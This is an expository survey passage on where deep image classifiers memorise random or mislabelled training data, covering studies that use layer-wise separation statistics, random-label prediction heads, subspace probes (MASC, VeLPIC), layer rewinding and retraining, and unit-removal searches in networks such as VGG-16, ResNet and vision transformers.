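Nearest-neighbour probes are not the only way to check whether a layer groups images by their random labels. Waagen, Rainey and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Inter-Layer Functional Mappings of Deep Learning Models*, measured how well each layer separates every pair of classes. They took the representations of 1,000 images from each of two classes and joined all 2,000 points into a minimal spanning tree, the network of links with the smallest total length that connects every point. If S is the number of links between images of different classes, and n and m are the class sizes,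 the separation is

H = 1 − S(n + m)/(2nm)

With 1,000 images in each class, H is 1 − S/1,000, where S is the number of links between images of different classes. H is close to 0 when the two classes are thoroughly mixed, because about half of the 1,999 links then connect different classes. It is 0.999 when the classes form two distant clouds joined by a single link.

Waagen and colleagues trained five networks, each with four convolutional layers followed by two dense ones, on CIFAR-10 with randomly permuted labels and no augmentation. They averaged H over the 45 pairs of random classes and recorded how much it changed at each step. No convolutional or pooling step changed it by more than 0.015. The first dense layer's weighted sums raised it by about 0.04, the ReLU that followed by about 0.20, and the final dense layer by about 0.75, after which the classes were almost perfectly separated.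 On held-out images, no layer consistently improved the separation of the random classes.

In networks trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels, the third and fourth convolutional layers also separated the classes better than before training. Waagen and colleagues concluded from their statistic that the dense layers were responsible for memorisation.

The size of the last jump shows why this needs care. The final layer computes ten weighted sums of the 512 activations below it. If these sums separate the random classes almost completely, a linear probe could already have read the labels from those activations, where H was only about 0.24. A flat boundary in 512 dimensions can typically split only about 1,000 unrelated points into two arbitrary groups, and the network had about 40,000 training images, so earlier layers must have made the classes easier to separate. The first dense layer, which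 has far more weights than the last, could have done most of this, but the statistic can't rule out a contribution from the convolutions that leaves distances between images almost unchanged.

### Extra random labels as a test of each layer

Training the whole network on random labels shows what it can memorise, but also changes every layer. A less invasive method is to train the network on its ordinary labels and use the random labels only for an extra head, as in the vision transformer experiment described earlier.

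Becker and Risse (2024), in *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric*, applied this to VGG-16 on CIFAR-100. They gave every image one of two random labels, so guessing would score 50%. Each head was a fresh copy of all the layers above its attachment point. At a copy depth of 1 it contained only the final layer, and at 16 the entire network.

Random-label accuracy rose steeply between copy depths of five and seven, counted from the output. This range is within the convolutional layers, since the boundary with the dense layers lies between depths three and four. A head attached after the ninth convolution could learn many more random labels than one attached after the eleventh. Becker and Risse interpret this range as the depth at which the network turns information about individual images into information about classes.

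Larger heads can also memorise more by themselves. To test this explanation, Becker and Risse widened the copied layers at a copy depth of three and found no significant increase in accuracy. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the head at that depth contains only dense layers. Increasing the copy depth from five to seven adds two convolutional layers to the head, which the test didn't cover.

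The location is still interesting because it roughly matches the one found by Stephenson and colleagues, who saw wrong labels begin to separate at the twelfth convolution of VGG-16. However, one experiment concerns extra labels that the network never trained on, while the other concerns labels that it did.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, a follow-up by Becker, Risse and two colleagues, replaced the copied layers with a single linear layer. The researchers connect the head's accuracy to Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how well a set of classifiers can fit noise. Toss a coin for each of m images to get a label σᵢ of +1 or −1, and find the classifier h in the set H that agrees best with the tosses. The complexity is the average of this best agreement over many rounds of tosses:

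R(H) = E[max over h of (1/m) Σᵢ σᵢh(xᵢ)]

If H contains a classifier for every possible labelling, R(H) is 1. If it contains only one, the agreements and disagreements cancel on average and R(H) is 0. With four images and a set made up of one classifier and its exact opposite, it is 0.375. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the set satisfies

error on new images ≤ training error + R(H) + 3√(log(2/δ)/2m)

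A set that can fit any labels has a complexity of 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. This is one reason the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues posed such a problem for theory.

For a head on a fixed layer, the "best classifier" is the best linear layer on that representation, so its accuracy measures how easily a linear readout can tell individual images apart at that depth. In the vision transformer (ViT-B/32, with 12 blocks and 100,000 possible random labels), this accuracy rose from almost 0% to about 70%. A head trained on a frozen, untrained transformer failed to learn the labels, so the rise came from the transformer's own training.

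The transformer's curve rises towards the output, whereas the heads on VGG-16 did better further from the output. The difference in heads may explain much of this. Early activations contain plenty of detail about individual images, and a head with many layers can extract it. A linear head can use that detail only if the network has already put it in a form that a linear function can read.

The depth at which a linear head succeeds also depends on training. When the researchers penalised the transformer for letting the head on the twelfth block succeed, accuracy fell at that block but rose at blocks 2 to 6. In a text classifier, accuracy peaked at the seventh of 12 blocks and then declined. In convolutional networks, they attached linear heads at only one depth, just before the final layer. The head learned every random label in the widest networks, and its accuracy across widths closely followed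 how well the whole network could fit random labels when trained on nothing else. The head is therefore a reasonable gauge of a convolutional network's overall capacity to memorise, but these experiments don't show how its accuracy varies with depth in such a network.

### Twenty networks with the same random labels

Networks that fit the same random labels can still classify new images differently. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 convolutional networks from different starting weights on CIFAR-10 with one fixed set of random labels. By the end of training, the networks' predictions on the training images were nearly identical. On new images, their predictions became more confident over training but also differed more between networks. Across starting weights, each of the ten classes was about equally likely to be predicted for a given new image.

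The disagreement among the 20 networks shows that they cannot all be giving a new image the label of its nearest training image under the same measure of similarity. It also contrasts with the alignment result, in which the statistics of the first-layer filters are predictable from one run to the next. The networks may therefore be similar mostly in their early layers, though Attri and Guth compared outputs and not hidden layers.

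They also found that the networks don't memorise each image independently. The number of epochs needed to reach 95% training accuracy fell as the dataset grew, roughly following

t = a + b/n

where n is the number of images. With a fixed batch size, a was 34.7 for random labels and b about 75,000. This gives about 59 epochs for 3,125 images but only 36 for 50,000. The effect also appeared when the researchers replaced the pictures with random pixels, so it doesn't require any shared visual structure.

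Part of the explanation may be that training needs a fixed number of image presentations to get started, which a larger dataset spreads over more images. Multiplying the formula by n gives a total of an + b presentations, or about 75,000 plus 34.7 for each image. The fixed part was nearly the same for true labels, random labels and random pixels. This can't be the whole explanation, because random labels still took fewer epochs on larger datasets when Attri and Guth kept the number of updates per epoch roughly constant, although they also raised the learning rate with dataset size in those runs.

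### Does full randomisation move memorisation earlier?

The shift that Collins and colleagues reported at p = 1 was already visible at conv2_1, the third of 11 convolutions, but they gave no phase boundaries for these networks.

The other evidence is against interpreting the shift as early layers grouping images by their random labels. Waagen and colleagues found almost no such grouping in any of their four convolutional layers. Stephenson and colleagues found none at the first and middle convolutions of three networks, even with fully permuted labels. In the residual network of Cohen and colleagues, random labels became readable only in the last layers.

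The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that full randomisation changes what the earlier layers do. In the unaugmented network of Anagnostidis and colleagues, the true classes had already become much harder to read at layers well before the encoder's output. Under partial noise, by contrast, VGG-16 separated the true classes increasingly well through most of its depth. This difference fits the earlier explanation that class features stop being useful once p reaches 1.

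The changing mix of images in each batch is a less likely cause. If Collins and colleagues grouped images by given label, a batch of 50 images labelled "dog" would contain 50 actual dogs at p = 0, about 14 at p = 80% and five at p = 100%. Most of the change happens by p = 80%, so the mix alone doesn't explain why the fully random networks stand out from the rest.

The difference at conv2_1 may not originate in that layer, because Collins and colleagues measured accuracy at the output. In a fully random network, every answer depends on details of the individual image, and the layers above may fail as soon as compression removes those details. Removing the same details could reduce accuracy less in a network that also uses class features, even if the two conv2_1 layers were equally compressible. Measuring the compression error at conv2_1, ‖A − UV‖², would test this.

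The early shift under fully random labels may depend on training without augmentation. Collins and colleagues don't mention using augmentation. When Anagnostidis and colleagues used it, the true classes could still be read from their encoder even at p = 1.

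## True labels that remain readable in a memorising network

Networks trained without augmentation can also keep the true classes readable, even after fitting wrong labels. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Simran Ketha and Venkatakrishnan Ramaswamy fitted simple probes to the layers of such networks and tested the probes on new images. One small convolutional network, trained on Fashion-MNIST with 80% of the labels redrawn, classified 25.6% of test images correctly. A probe on one of its layers reached 73.9%, even though it was fitted with the same noisy labels.

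Latent generalisation is true-label information that a probe can read from a network's layers even though the output does not use it. If this information is still readable close to the output, late layers may add the wrong labels without erasing the true classes. The evidence for this is good in some networks and weak in others, and is stronger for new images than for memorised ones.

### Classifying by angle

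The main probe is the Minimum Angle Subspace Classifier (MASC), which treats one layer's activations for an image as a vector. For each class, principal component analysis finds the directions along which the vectors of that class's training images extend furthest. MASC keeps enough directions to cover 99% of the variance, and these span a subspace through the origin. It assigns a new image to the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with the image's vector.

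Suppose a layer has only two units and places every dog at (2, 1) and every airplane at (1, 2). Five training images are labelled "dog", but one of them is an airplane. Five more are labelled "airplane", but one is a dog. If MASC keeps one direction per class, each subspace is a line through the origin. With correct labels, the dog line would lie at 26.6° to the horizontal axis and the airplane line at 63.4°. The wrong labels tilt them to 32.9° and 57.1°.

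The mislabelled dog lies at 26.6°, which is 6.3° from the "dog" line and 30.5° from the "airplane" line. MASC therefore returns its true label, "dog", even though this image helped to determine the "airplane" line. The four correctly labelled images in each class outweigh the wrong one. Even with 80% of labels redrawn, dogs are still the largest group among images labelled "dog", so the subspace can lean towards them.

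The example also shows that keeping too many directions can make the classes impossible to tell apart. The first direction covers only about 94% of the variance here, so a 99% rule would keep both. Each subspace would then fill the whole plane, and every image would make an angle of zero with both classes. This is less likely in real layers, which have hundreds or thousands of units. But for two of the networks, subspaces covering 75%, 50% or 25% of the variance, or even a single direction, often gave higher test accuracy than the 99% rule.

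### The probe against the network's own answer

Ketha and Ramaswamy trained a perceptron with four hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, along with the convolutional networks in the table below. The small convolutional network has six convolutional and three dense layers. They varied label noise from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points, redrawing labels from all classes, and trained each network three times without dropout or early stopping. Most networks fitted at least 99% of their training labels, but the small convolutional network fitted only 92% on Fashion-MNIST with 80% noise.

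They fitted MASC once with the given labels and once with the true labels of the same training images. The table lists test accuracy for the network and for the best layer under each set of labels.

| Network and dataset | Network, 40% noise | Given-label MASC | True-label MASC | Network, 80% noise | Given-label MASC | True-label MASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 69.4% | 95.2% | 96.9% | 28.3% | 85.2% | 96.1% |
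| Small network, Fashion-MNIST | 61.4% | 81.9% | 81.7% | 25.6% | 73.9% | 79.9% |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 46.2% | 49.0% | 52.4% | 18.3% | 29.3% | 43.7% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 20.5% | 31.4% | 34.7% | 3.4% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet | 5.4% | 8.4% | 10.0% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 51.5% | 62.0% | 68.1% | 20.0% | 43.9% | 65.8% |

At noise levels from 20% to 80%, given-label MASC beat the network in every case except ResNet-18 at 20%, where it was 0.3 points lower. It uses only labels that the network had in training, so missing information can't be the only reason for the network's poor test accuracy. Five other probes, including logistic regression and nearest neighbours, gave broadly similar results, and no probe was consistently best.

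True-label MASC uses tens of thousands of correct labels that the network never had, so it tests whether a layer's arrangement of images still suits the true classes. It doesn't test whether anyone could recover those classes from the noisy data alone. Li, Zhang and Xu (2020), in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, had used a milder version of this test, fitting a linear model to a noisily trained network's representations with a small set of correct labels.

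At 100% noise, the given labels carry no signal, so only true-label MASC is informative. Its accuracy still reached 69% on Fashion-MNIST and 95% with the perceptron on MNIST, but only 4% with AlexNet on CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 1%.

The size of these effects is clearer than the depth at which they occur. In the small networks and AlexNet, the researchers probed only the flattened output of the convolutional part and the dense layers after it, so the comparison doesn't cover individual convolutions. On Fashion-MNIST, MASC did well on the flattened output and worse on the later dense layers. In ResNet-18, which they probed throughout, MASC did best on the earliest layers, just before and just after the first residual block.

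Training adds little to the accuracy of those early layers. Before the first block of ResNet-18, given-label MASC scored about the same on the untrained network as at the end of training, and at high noise levels the untrained score already exceeded the network's best early-stopped accuracy. The layer has 16,384 activations per image, and even random filters preserve much of what distinguishes one image from another. Untrained layers also gave above-chance accuracy in the other networks, but training usually improved it in at least one layer. The results for the small networks are therefore better evidence that a memorising network retains something it has learned.

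### New images and memorised images

All the accuracies in the table are for new images. A stricter test is whether MASC recovers the true class of a training image whose wrong label the network has fitted. At 40% noise, given-label MASC at the best layer recovered the true class for 91% of the mislabelled images on MNIST and 79% on Fashion-MNIST, but only 12% on CIFAR-10 with the small network and 0.4% on CIFAR-100 with AlexNet.

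*Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* cites AlexNet's accuracy of about 60% on the true training labels as a sign that a layer retains them. But at 40% label noise with 100 classes, 60.4% of the training labels are still correct, so a probe that returned the label each example was trained on would score the same.

AlexNet's result may be due more to the probe than to the network. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and AlexNet's largest dense layers have 4,096 units, so a subspace with a few hundred directions can pass very close to every image used to fit it. The angle between each training image and the subspace of its given label is then almost zero. On MNIST, each class has about 6,000 images but the flattened layer has only 576 units, too few for each image to have its own direction.

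The researchers confirmed that MASC can memorise by itself. They took networks trained only on true labels and fitted MASC to shuffled labels. On AlexNet, MASC reproduced the shuffled labels with high accuracy.

The difference between new and memorised images also affected an attempt to repair the networks. Ketha and Ramaswamy relabelled the training set with the best layer's predictions and trained the network for up to 30 more epochs. Relabelling removed 89% of the wrong labels on MNIST at 40% noise, and the retrained network did better on test images. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, relabelling left the number of wrong labels almost unchanged, and retraining helped little. The procedure needed some correct labels, because the researchers used a fifth of the test set to choose the layer and decide when to stop.

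### Latent generalisation during training

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, followed the same kinds of network through training. In most of them, the test accuracies of given-label MASC and the network rose together until the network's accuracy peaked. The network's accuracy then fell sharply as it memorised, while MASC's accuracy at the best layers fell less and levelled off higher. So the latent generalisation at the end of training is mostly left over from early training, before the network fitted the wrong labels.

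The two curves could also part because MASC is more powerful than the network's final layer. Let p₁ᶜ to p_kᶜ be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace of class c. Choosing the smallest angle is equivalent to choosing the class with the highest

score_c(x) = (x · p₁ᶜ)² + … + (x · p_kᶜ)²

The squares make MASC a quadratic classifier, with curved boundaries between classes. A final layer computes only weighted sums, so it might be unable to use the label information that MASC extracts.

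To test this, Ketha and Ramaswamy built a linear counterpart, the Vector Linear Probe Intermediate-layer Classifier (VeLPIC). It keeps only the first principal direction of each class, as a vector v_c of length 1, and points it towards the side on which the class's training images lie on average. The score is then

score_c(x) = x · v_c

In the two-unit example, the mislabelled dog scores 2.22 for "dog" and 1.93 for "airplane", so VeLPIC also returns its true class.

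VeLPIC often did better than MASC, especially at high noise levels. On Fashion-MNIST, it recovered the true labels from the later dense layers about as well as MASC had from the earlier ones. So the true classes were readable close to the output, but MASC had missed them there. In the early layers of ResNet-18, however, MASC did much better than VeLPIC.

Not all linear probes recovered the true labels well. The accuracy of a logistic regression probe, fitted to the given labels by minimising its errors, fell with the network's at one or more layers of most networks, while VeLPIC's stayed higher at most layers. Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest that logistic regression does worse because it tries to fit the wrong labels. VeLPIC only summarises each class by its main direction, so a single mislabelled image has little influence. The choice of probe could therefore change an experimenter's conclusion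 about whether a layer had kept the true classes.

### Replacing the final weights

Because VeLPIC is linear, it can replace a network's last layer. That layer multiplies the final hidden representation x by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b. Ketha and Ramaswamy replaced the row of W for each class with that class's vector v_c, fitted with the noisy labels, and set b to zero. Without further training, the edited network makes the same predictions as VeLPIC applied to the last hidden layer.

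In most of the networks, applying the edit at any epoch late in training immediately raised test accuracy. In several networks trained with partial label noise, accuracy on the given training labels settled near the share of those labels that were true, which is 64% at 40% noise with ten classes. The edited network would reach about this accuracy if it recognised nearly all the correctly labelled images and stopped giving the others their wrong labels. A different mix of correctly and wrongly labelled images could produce the same combined accuracy, but given the rise in test accuracy, this is the most likely explanation.

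For these networks, the edit is stronger evidence about where memorisation sits than a probe's score. It improved classification of new images by changing only the last weight matrix, so the late hidden layers must already have contained information about the true classes in a form that a weighted sum could use.

The edit's success doesn't show that the last layer had stored the wrong labels. If earlier layers had marked each mislabelled image, the edit would leave those marks in place and only stop the network from using them. The edit also restored accuracy at a different point in the network from the rewinding experiment, in which Stephenson and colleagues reset the last convolution of VGG-16 and kept all the dense layers. The networks differ, but the two results suggest the harm to test accuracy depends on how the late layers work together, so changing any one of several layers might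 reduce it.

Further training tended to undo the benefit of the edit. Ketha and Ramaswamy made the edit at epoch 40 and then trained on the noisy labels for another 60 epochs, with one run per setting. Test accuracy usually rose at once and then declined, though in most cases not as far as without the edit. The small network lost little on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST at low and moderate noise. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy soon returned to roughly what it would have been without the edit. The perceptron on CIFAR-10 with 80% noise ended up worse than it did without the edit.

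ResNet-18 was the main exception to the edit's success. None of the probes found better latent generalisation in its later layers than in its output, so the edit had nothing to transfer, and it made the network worse at low noise levels. The early layers contained more true-label information, but no method yet exists for transferring it to the output.

Language models can show a similar order of events. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on four-digit additions, 5% of them with wrong answers. They then applied the model's output layer to its earlier representations of the sums whose wrong answers it had memorised. At layer 2 this gave the correct first digit about half the time, but by layer 3 it almost always gave the memorised one. A different readout might still have recovered the correct digit at layer 3.

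### Tangled classes that a probe can still read

These results seem to conflict with Stephenson and colleagues' finding that memorisation re-tangles the true classes in the last few layers of VGG-16. In their two-dimensional map of the network's final features, the mislabelled images also no longer separated by true class after training. But a two-dimensional map leaves out most of a layer's directions, and the classes may still differ along some of them.

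Manifold capacity and probe accuracy can also differ on the same layer, because a few displaced images per class can lower capacity a lot while barely affecting a probe. Suppose a layer with one unit places 49 dogs at 0 and one dog at 10, and 49 airplanes at 10 and one airplane at 0. A probe with its boundary at 5 classifies 98% of the images correctly. Capacity requires a boundary with every dog on one side and every airplane on the other, and no such boundary exists here. The layer would need further features to separate the two stray images from their neighbours.

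The two measures also partly agree, since MASC's accuracy usually fell somewhat after the network's peak. "Re-tangled" here means harder to separate, and a probe can still do better than the output when this happens. The probes and the capacity measurements agree in ResNet-18, where late layers gave no advantage over the output.

How well a measure separates memorised images from clean ones can depend on the data used to compute it. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) examines the directions to which a network's output is most sensitive. In a late convolutional layer, directions computed from correctly labelled images alone distinguished memorised images from clean ones. Including wrongly labelled images in the computation reduced the difference. In the first layer, the difference appeared either way.

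## Resetting and retraining single layers of residual networks

Rewinding one late layer of VGG-16 restored most of its lost test accuracy, which suggested that memorisation happens in late layers. Maini and colleagues ran similar tests on residual networks and measured directly how many of the wrong labels the networks still returned. After they reset late layers, the networks still returned most of them. They concluded that a small number of units in various layers accounts for memorisation, and that it is not confined to the last layers or any other fixed set of layers.

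They trained ResNet-9, ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN. They gave 10% of the training images a randomly chosen wrong label, which comes to 5,000 images on CIFAR-10. Training lasted 50 epochs, and the learning rate peaked at epoch 10. They repeated the layer tests with 5% and 20% of the labels wrong. In the two larger networks, they treated each block of layers as one unit, so a "layer" in their results can contain several convolutions.

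### How strongly wrong labels push on each layer

Gradient accounting compares how much clean and mislabelled images influence each layer's weights. For each layer, Maini and colleagues computed one gradient from the clean images, g_c, and another from the mislabelled images, g_n, then compared their lengths, adjusted for the number of weights in the layer. If the last layers did the memorising, mislabelled images should dominate the gradient there.

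Mislabelled and clean images contributed about equally to the gradient in every layer, although only a tenth of the images had wrong labels, so a mislabelled image had roughly ten times the influence of a clean one. The gradients from the two groups pointed in nearly opposite directions. For most of epochs 10 to 30, the cosine of the angle between them was below −0.75 in every layer, where −1 would mean exactly opposite. Changes that helped the network fit the wrong labels therefore tended to make it worse on the correct ones.

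The equal contributions are weaker evidence about depth than they seem. Maini and colleagues report that the total gradient, g_c + g_n, was much shorter than either part. Two vectors that nearly cancel must have similar lengths. For example, if g_c has length 1 and the total has length 0.2, g_n must have a length between 0.8 and 1.2. The two gradients will therefore have similar lengths in every layer where they nearly cancel, regardless of which layers store the labels.

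Gradients also did poorly in a test where the experimenters knew which layers had memorised the wrong labels. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* describes 12-layer language models trained so that a task with wrong labels could change only two chosen layers. The layer that the gradient analysis ranked highest was one of those two only slightly more than 60% of the time. Probes trained to detect mislabelled examples did about as well. Retraining layers, or swapping them with those of a network trained on correct labels, identified the right layers almost every time. However, the test favours these two methods because they change a network layer by layer, as the experimenters did to train in the wrong labels.

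### Rewinding, scored on the wrong labels

Maini and colleagues saved each network's weights after every epoch. They then reset one layer at a time to its weights from an earlier epoch and measured accuracy separately on the clean and the mislabelled training images.

Accuracy on the mislabelled images had stayed below 20% until epoch 30. If the final layers had stored the wrong labels, rewinding one of them to an earlier epoch should have removed most of those labels, but it had little effect. (Elsewhere the paper dates the learning of the wrong labels to epochs 10 to 30. The timing matters, because a layer rewound to an epoch after most of the memorisation would keep what it had stored.)

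Rewinding did more damage in other layers, and the depth of those layers varied with the network and the dataset. In ResNet-50, the third block mattered most on CIFAR-10 and the fourth on MNIST. Maini and colleagues follow the standard naming, in which the fourth block is the last one before the classifier, so their results show that late layers can matter.

The layers that mattered for the wrong labels also tended to matter for the correct ones. Resetting such a layer may break the network as a whole, in which case its failure to reproduce the wrong labels is little evidence of where they were stored.

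### Why VGG-16 seemed to give the opposite result

The two sets of rewinding experiments differed in almost every respect.

| | VGG-16 study | Residual-network study |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | VGG-16, also ResNet-18 and AlexNet | ResNet-9, ResNet-50, small vision transformer |
| Datasets | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, MNIST, SVHN |
| Label noise | 50%, redrawn from all classes | 10%, always a wrong class; also 5% and 20% |
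| Training length | 1,000 epochs | 50 epochs |
| Accuracy scored on | Test images, and the training set as a whole | Clean and mislabelled training images separately |
| Effect of rewinding late layers | Test accuracy largely recovers | Most wrong labels remain |

The studies measured different things, so both results could be true of the same network. Rewinding might make the network more accurate on new images without changing the wrong labels it gives to most of the memorised ones.

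The training-set results of Stephenson and colleagues give this some support. Rewinding late layers to earlier epochs reduced training accuracy less than rewinding early layers did, as Maini and colleagues also found. But a rewound network that predicted the true class of every training image would still have matched about 50.5% of the training labels. Stephenson and colleagues give no figures for training accuracy at the epochs where test accuracy recovered, and Maini and colleagues don't report test accuracy after rewinding.

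Skip connections are another possible explanation. A residual block adds its input x to the result of its convolutions, F(x):

y = x + F(x)

If an earlier layer has marked a mislabelled image, the mark is part of x and can reach the next block even after an experimenter resets F. VGG-16 has no such bypass, so everything must pass through the reset convolution. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang and colleagues found a related difference in networks trained on correct labels. The layers that could not tolerate a reset were near the input in VGG networks but occurred throughout residual networks, because each group of blocks behaved rather like a small network of its own. The first block of a group changes the size of the representation, so its skip connection can't just copy the input. Many of the other blocks still worked after the researchers replaced all their weights with new random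 ones, perhaps because the copied input dominated their output.

Skip connections can't be the whole explanation, though, because Stephenson and colleagues saw a similar recovery in ResNet-18. Their experiment tests how skip connections affect test accuracy, but not how they affect the wrong labels, which Maini and colleagues scored only in networks with skip connections.

The noise level may matter because it determines how much a network has to store. Specifying one of 100 classes takes log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 bits, and specifying one of nine wrong classes takes log₂(9) ≈ 3.2 bits. The 25,000 redrawn labels in the VGG-16 experiment therefore contain about 166,000 bits, compared with about 16,000 bits for the 5,000 wrong CIFAR-10 labels. A network with ten times as much to memorise might use its layers differently. Maini and colleagues mention no effect of noise level on which layers mattered, but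 they tested rewinding only up to 20% noise. Lower noise also harms test accuracy less, so rewinding has less accuracy to restore.

Neither study isolated the effect of training length. Over 1,000 epochs, a late layer has much more time to change after the network has fitted its labels, so rewinding it may undo more. The studies also used different optimisers and learning rates, so the number of epochs alone doesn't show how far the weights moved.

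The difference in scoring is the simplest explanation, because it doesn't require the networks to have memorised in different ways. To test it, an experimenter could rewind the last convolution of a single VGG-16 network, then measure accuracy on test images and on the mislabelled images, scoring the latter against both their true and their given labels.

### Retraining a reset layer on clean images

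Rewinding can mislead because layers learn at different speeds. If a layer hardly changes after epoch 10, rewinding it to epoch 10 has little effect, whatever the layer has stored.

Maini and colleagues reset one layer of ResNet-9 to its random starting weights, froze the others and retrained the reset layer for up to 20 epochs on clean images only. For most layers, including the last few, accuracy on the mislabelled images rose to nearly 100%. For example, the network again classified a mislabelled dog as an airplane, even though the retraining data contained neither that image nor its wrong label. The other layers must have retained the information needed to identify that image, so the reset layer only had to relearn a general function that passed this information on.

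High accuracy on the wrong labels therefore shows that a layer is redundant, meaning that the network can produce those labels without what the layer learned from the mislabelled images. Low accuracy doesn't show that the layer stored them, as the earlier doubling example illustrates. In that example, layer 2 placed one mislabelled dog at 0.1, and later layers doubled this until it reached 6.4 at layer 8, closer to the airplanes at 10 than to the other dogs at 0.

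Suppose an experimenter resets layer 6 and retrains it on clean images of dogs and airplanes. The layer must send 0 to 0 and 10 to 10. It can do this by doubling each value, with a cap of 10, or by copying each value unchanged. Doubling brings back the mislabelled dog's wrong label, but with copying the dog reaches only 3.2 at layer 8 and is classified as a dog. Because the clean images don't favour either rule, the wrong label may disappear even though layer 6 never stored anything about that dog.

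When layer 5 of ResNet-9 was retrained on MNIST, accuracy on the mislabelled images rose above 70% partway through but ended below 10%. By the reasoning of Maini and colleagues, the temporary peak shows that the other layers contained most of the information. Yet their appendix describes layers 4 and 5 as "important for memorization", which a failed retraining can't establish.

The redundancy of most layers also does not show that memorisation is spread across the network. If layer 4 alone had stored the wrong labels, every other layer would appear redundant. If two layers each held a complete copy, both would appear redundant, although resetting them together would remove the labels. The retraining results are good evidence that the last layers are not the only place the labels are stored, but distinguishing among the remaining possibilities requires changing several layers at once.

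*Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* reports such a test in language models fine-tuned on data with 15% of the labels changed to a wrong class. In most cases, retraining or swapping any one of the 12 layers undid less than 15% of the memorisation that changing all 12 undid. For the two tasks examined most closely, undoing it fully required changing 7 to 10 consecutive layers. Replacing the bottom six layers kept mislabelled examples from moving to their wrong class on every task, but replacing the top six did so on only a few. In these models, many layers gradually move an example towards its wrong class, and changing early layers is the most effective way to stop this. Image networks may not behave the same way.

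### The depth at which unusual images fit

Maini and colleagues repeated the layer tests without label noise, on unusual images with a consistency score below 0.5. Networks trained without such an image classify it correctly less than half the time. The influence on the gradients and the effects of rewinding were again spread over many layers. When the researchers retrained any one layer on typical images only, accuracy on the unusual images reached 100%, so no layer stood out as necessary.

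This result is weaker evidence than the one for wrong labels. A photograph with a score of 0.4 has a 40% chance of being classified correctly without any memorisation, so the retrained layer may have recovered some of these labels by generalising. It could not have recovered randomly assigned wrong labels this way.

In *Neural Representations Reveal Distinct Modes of Class Fitting in Residual Convolutional Networks*, Jamroż and Kurdziel (2022) directly compared different depths of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-100 and on Mini-ImageNet, a smaller dataset drawn from ImageNet. They compared images with leave-one-out memorisation scores above 0.9 against two groups of the same size, one chosen at random and one with the lowest scores.

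At the end of each of the network's four blocks, they estimated a probability distribution for the representations of each class, separately for each group of images. They then measured how different the classes were, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two classes with densities p and q, this is

D(p‖q) = E[log p(x) − log q(x)]

where the average is over representations x drawn from p. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they separate.

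For both memorised and typical images, the classes separated mostly between the second and third blocks. They separated slightly less clearly for memorised images, but these images didn't require a separate set of late layers.

This seems to conflict with the finding that prediction depth tends to be greater for images with high memorisation scores. The measures can disagree because prediction depth follows individual images, while the divergence compares whole distributions. If a class's memorised images overlap slightly more with other classes after the third block, the vote there will misclassify some of them and their predictions will settle later, even though the class as a whole has already separated. Four measurement points are also too few to detect a delay of one or two layers within a block.

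Image encoders trained without labels show a similar spread. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, compared an encoder trained on a given image with one that had never trained on it. At each layer they measured the average distance between altered copies of the image, d_f in the first encoder and d_g in the second, and defined memorisation as

(d_g − d_f) / (d_g + d_f)

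A score of 0 means that training on the image made no difference, and a score near 1 means that it drew the image's copies much closer together. In a ResNet-9 encoder, the average for the 50 most memorised images rose from 0.144 at the first layer to 0.817 at the eighth. Every layer contributed between 0.076 and 0.120 to the rise, so the high final scores don't mean that memorisation happened mainly in the late layers. The most memorised images also changed with depth. Only 16 of the first layer's top 100 were still in the top 100 at the eighth, compared with 94 of the seventh layer's. These encoders learn to recognise altered copies of an image, so their scores don't measure where a classifier fits a wrong label.

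### How many units it takes to change an answer

Since whole layers gave no clear location, Maini and colleagues looked at individual units, mostly single channels of a convolution. For one image at a time, they searched for units that supported the network's answer but mattered little for other images. At each step, they used the gradient of

loss on this image − average loss on a random batch

to choose a unit, set its activation to zero, and repeated the process until the network's answer changed. To avoid exploiting tiny quirks of the input, they averaged the network's predictions over five copies of the image with random noise added.

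The search was run on 1,000 clean and 1,000 mislabelled CIFAR-10 images in ResNet-9. On average, changing the network's prediction took the removal of 5.1 units for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a clean one. More than 90% of the mislabelled images needed fewer than ten. Accuracy on the rest of the training set was also about ten points higher after removing the units for a mislabelled image than after removing those for a clean one.

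The chosen units came from several layers, and their distribution over depth was similar for clean and mislabelled images. This is the study's most direct evidence against a separate group of memorising layers.

The counts measure how easily the prediction for one image can be changed without disrupting others. This is related to memorisation but doesn't show how much of the network stores a label, so the low count of 5.1 doesn't mean that five units store it. A mislabelled dog still looks like a dog, so much of the network may already favour the true class, and slightly weakening the wrong answer may be enough to change the prediction. The search also avoids units that predictions for other images depend on. A correctly labelled dog shares many of its supporting units with other dogs, so its prediction is harder to change without damaging theirs.

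The count is still useful for finding labelling errors. A randomly chosen mislabelled CIFAR-10 image has a lower count than a randomly chosen clean one about 89% of the time. Ranking images by how late the network learned them gives 87%, and a method based on how quickly it forgets them gives 93%.

The same search also separates unusual images with correct labels from common ones. Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025), in *FairDropout*, trained ResNet-50 to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces in which only 1% of the training images show blond men. Images of blond men required removing fewer units than other images did. In about 75% of cases, removing the units found for one of these images improved test accuracy on the network's worst-performing group, so in this network, memorised details of individual men often interfered with recognising others.

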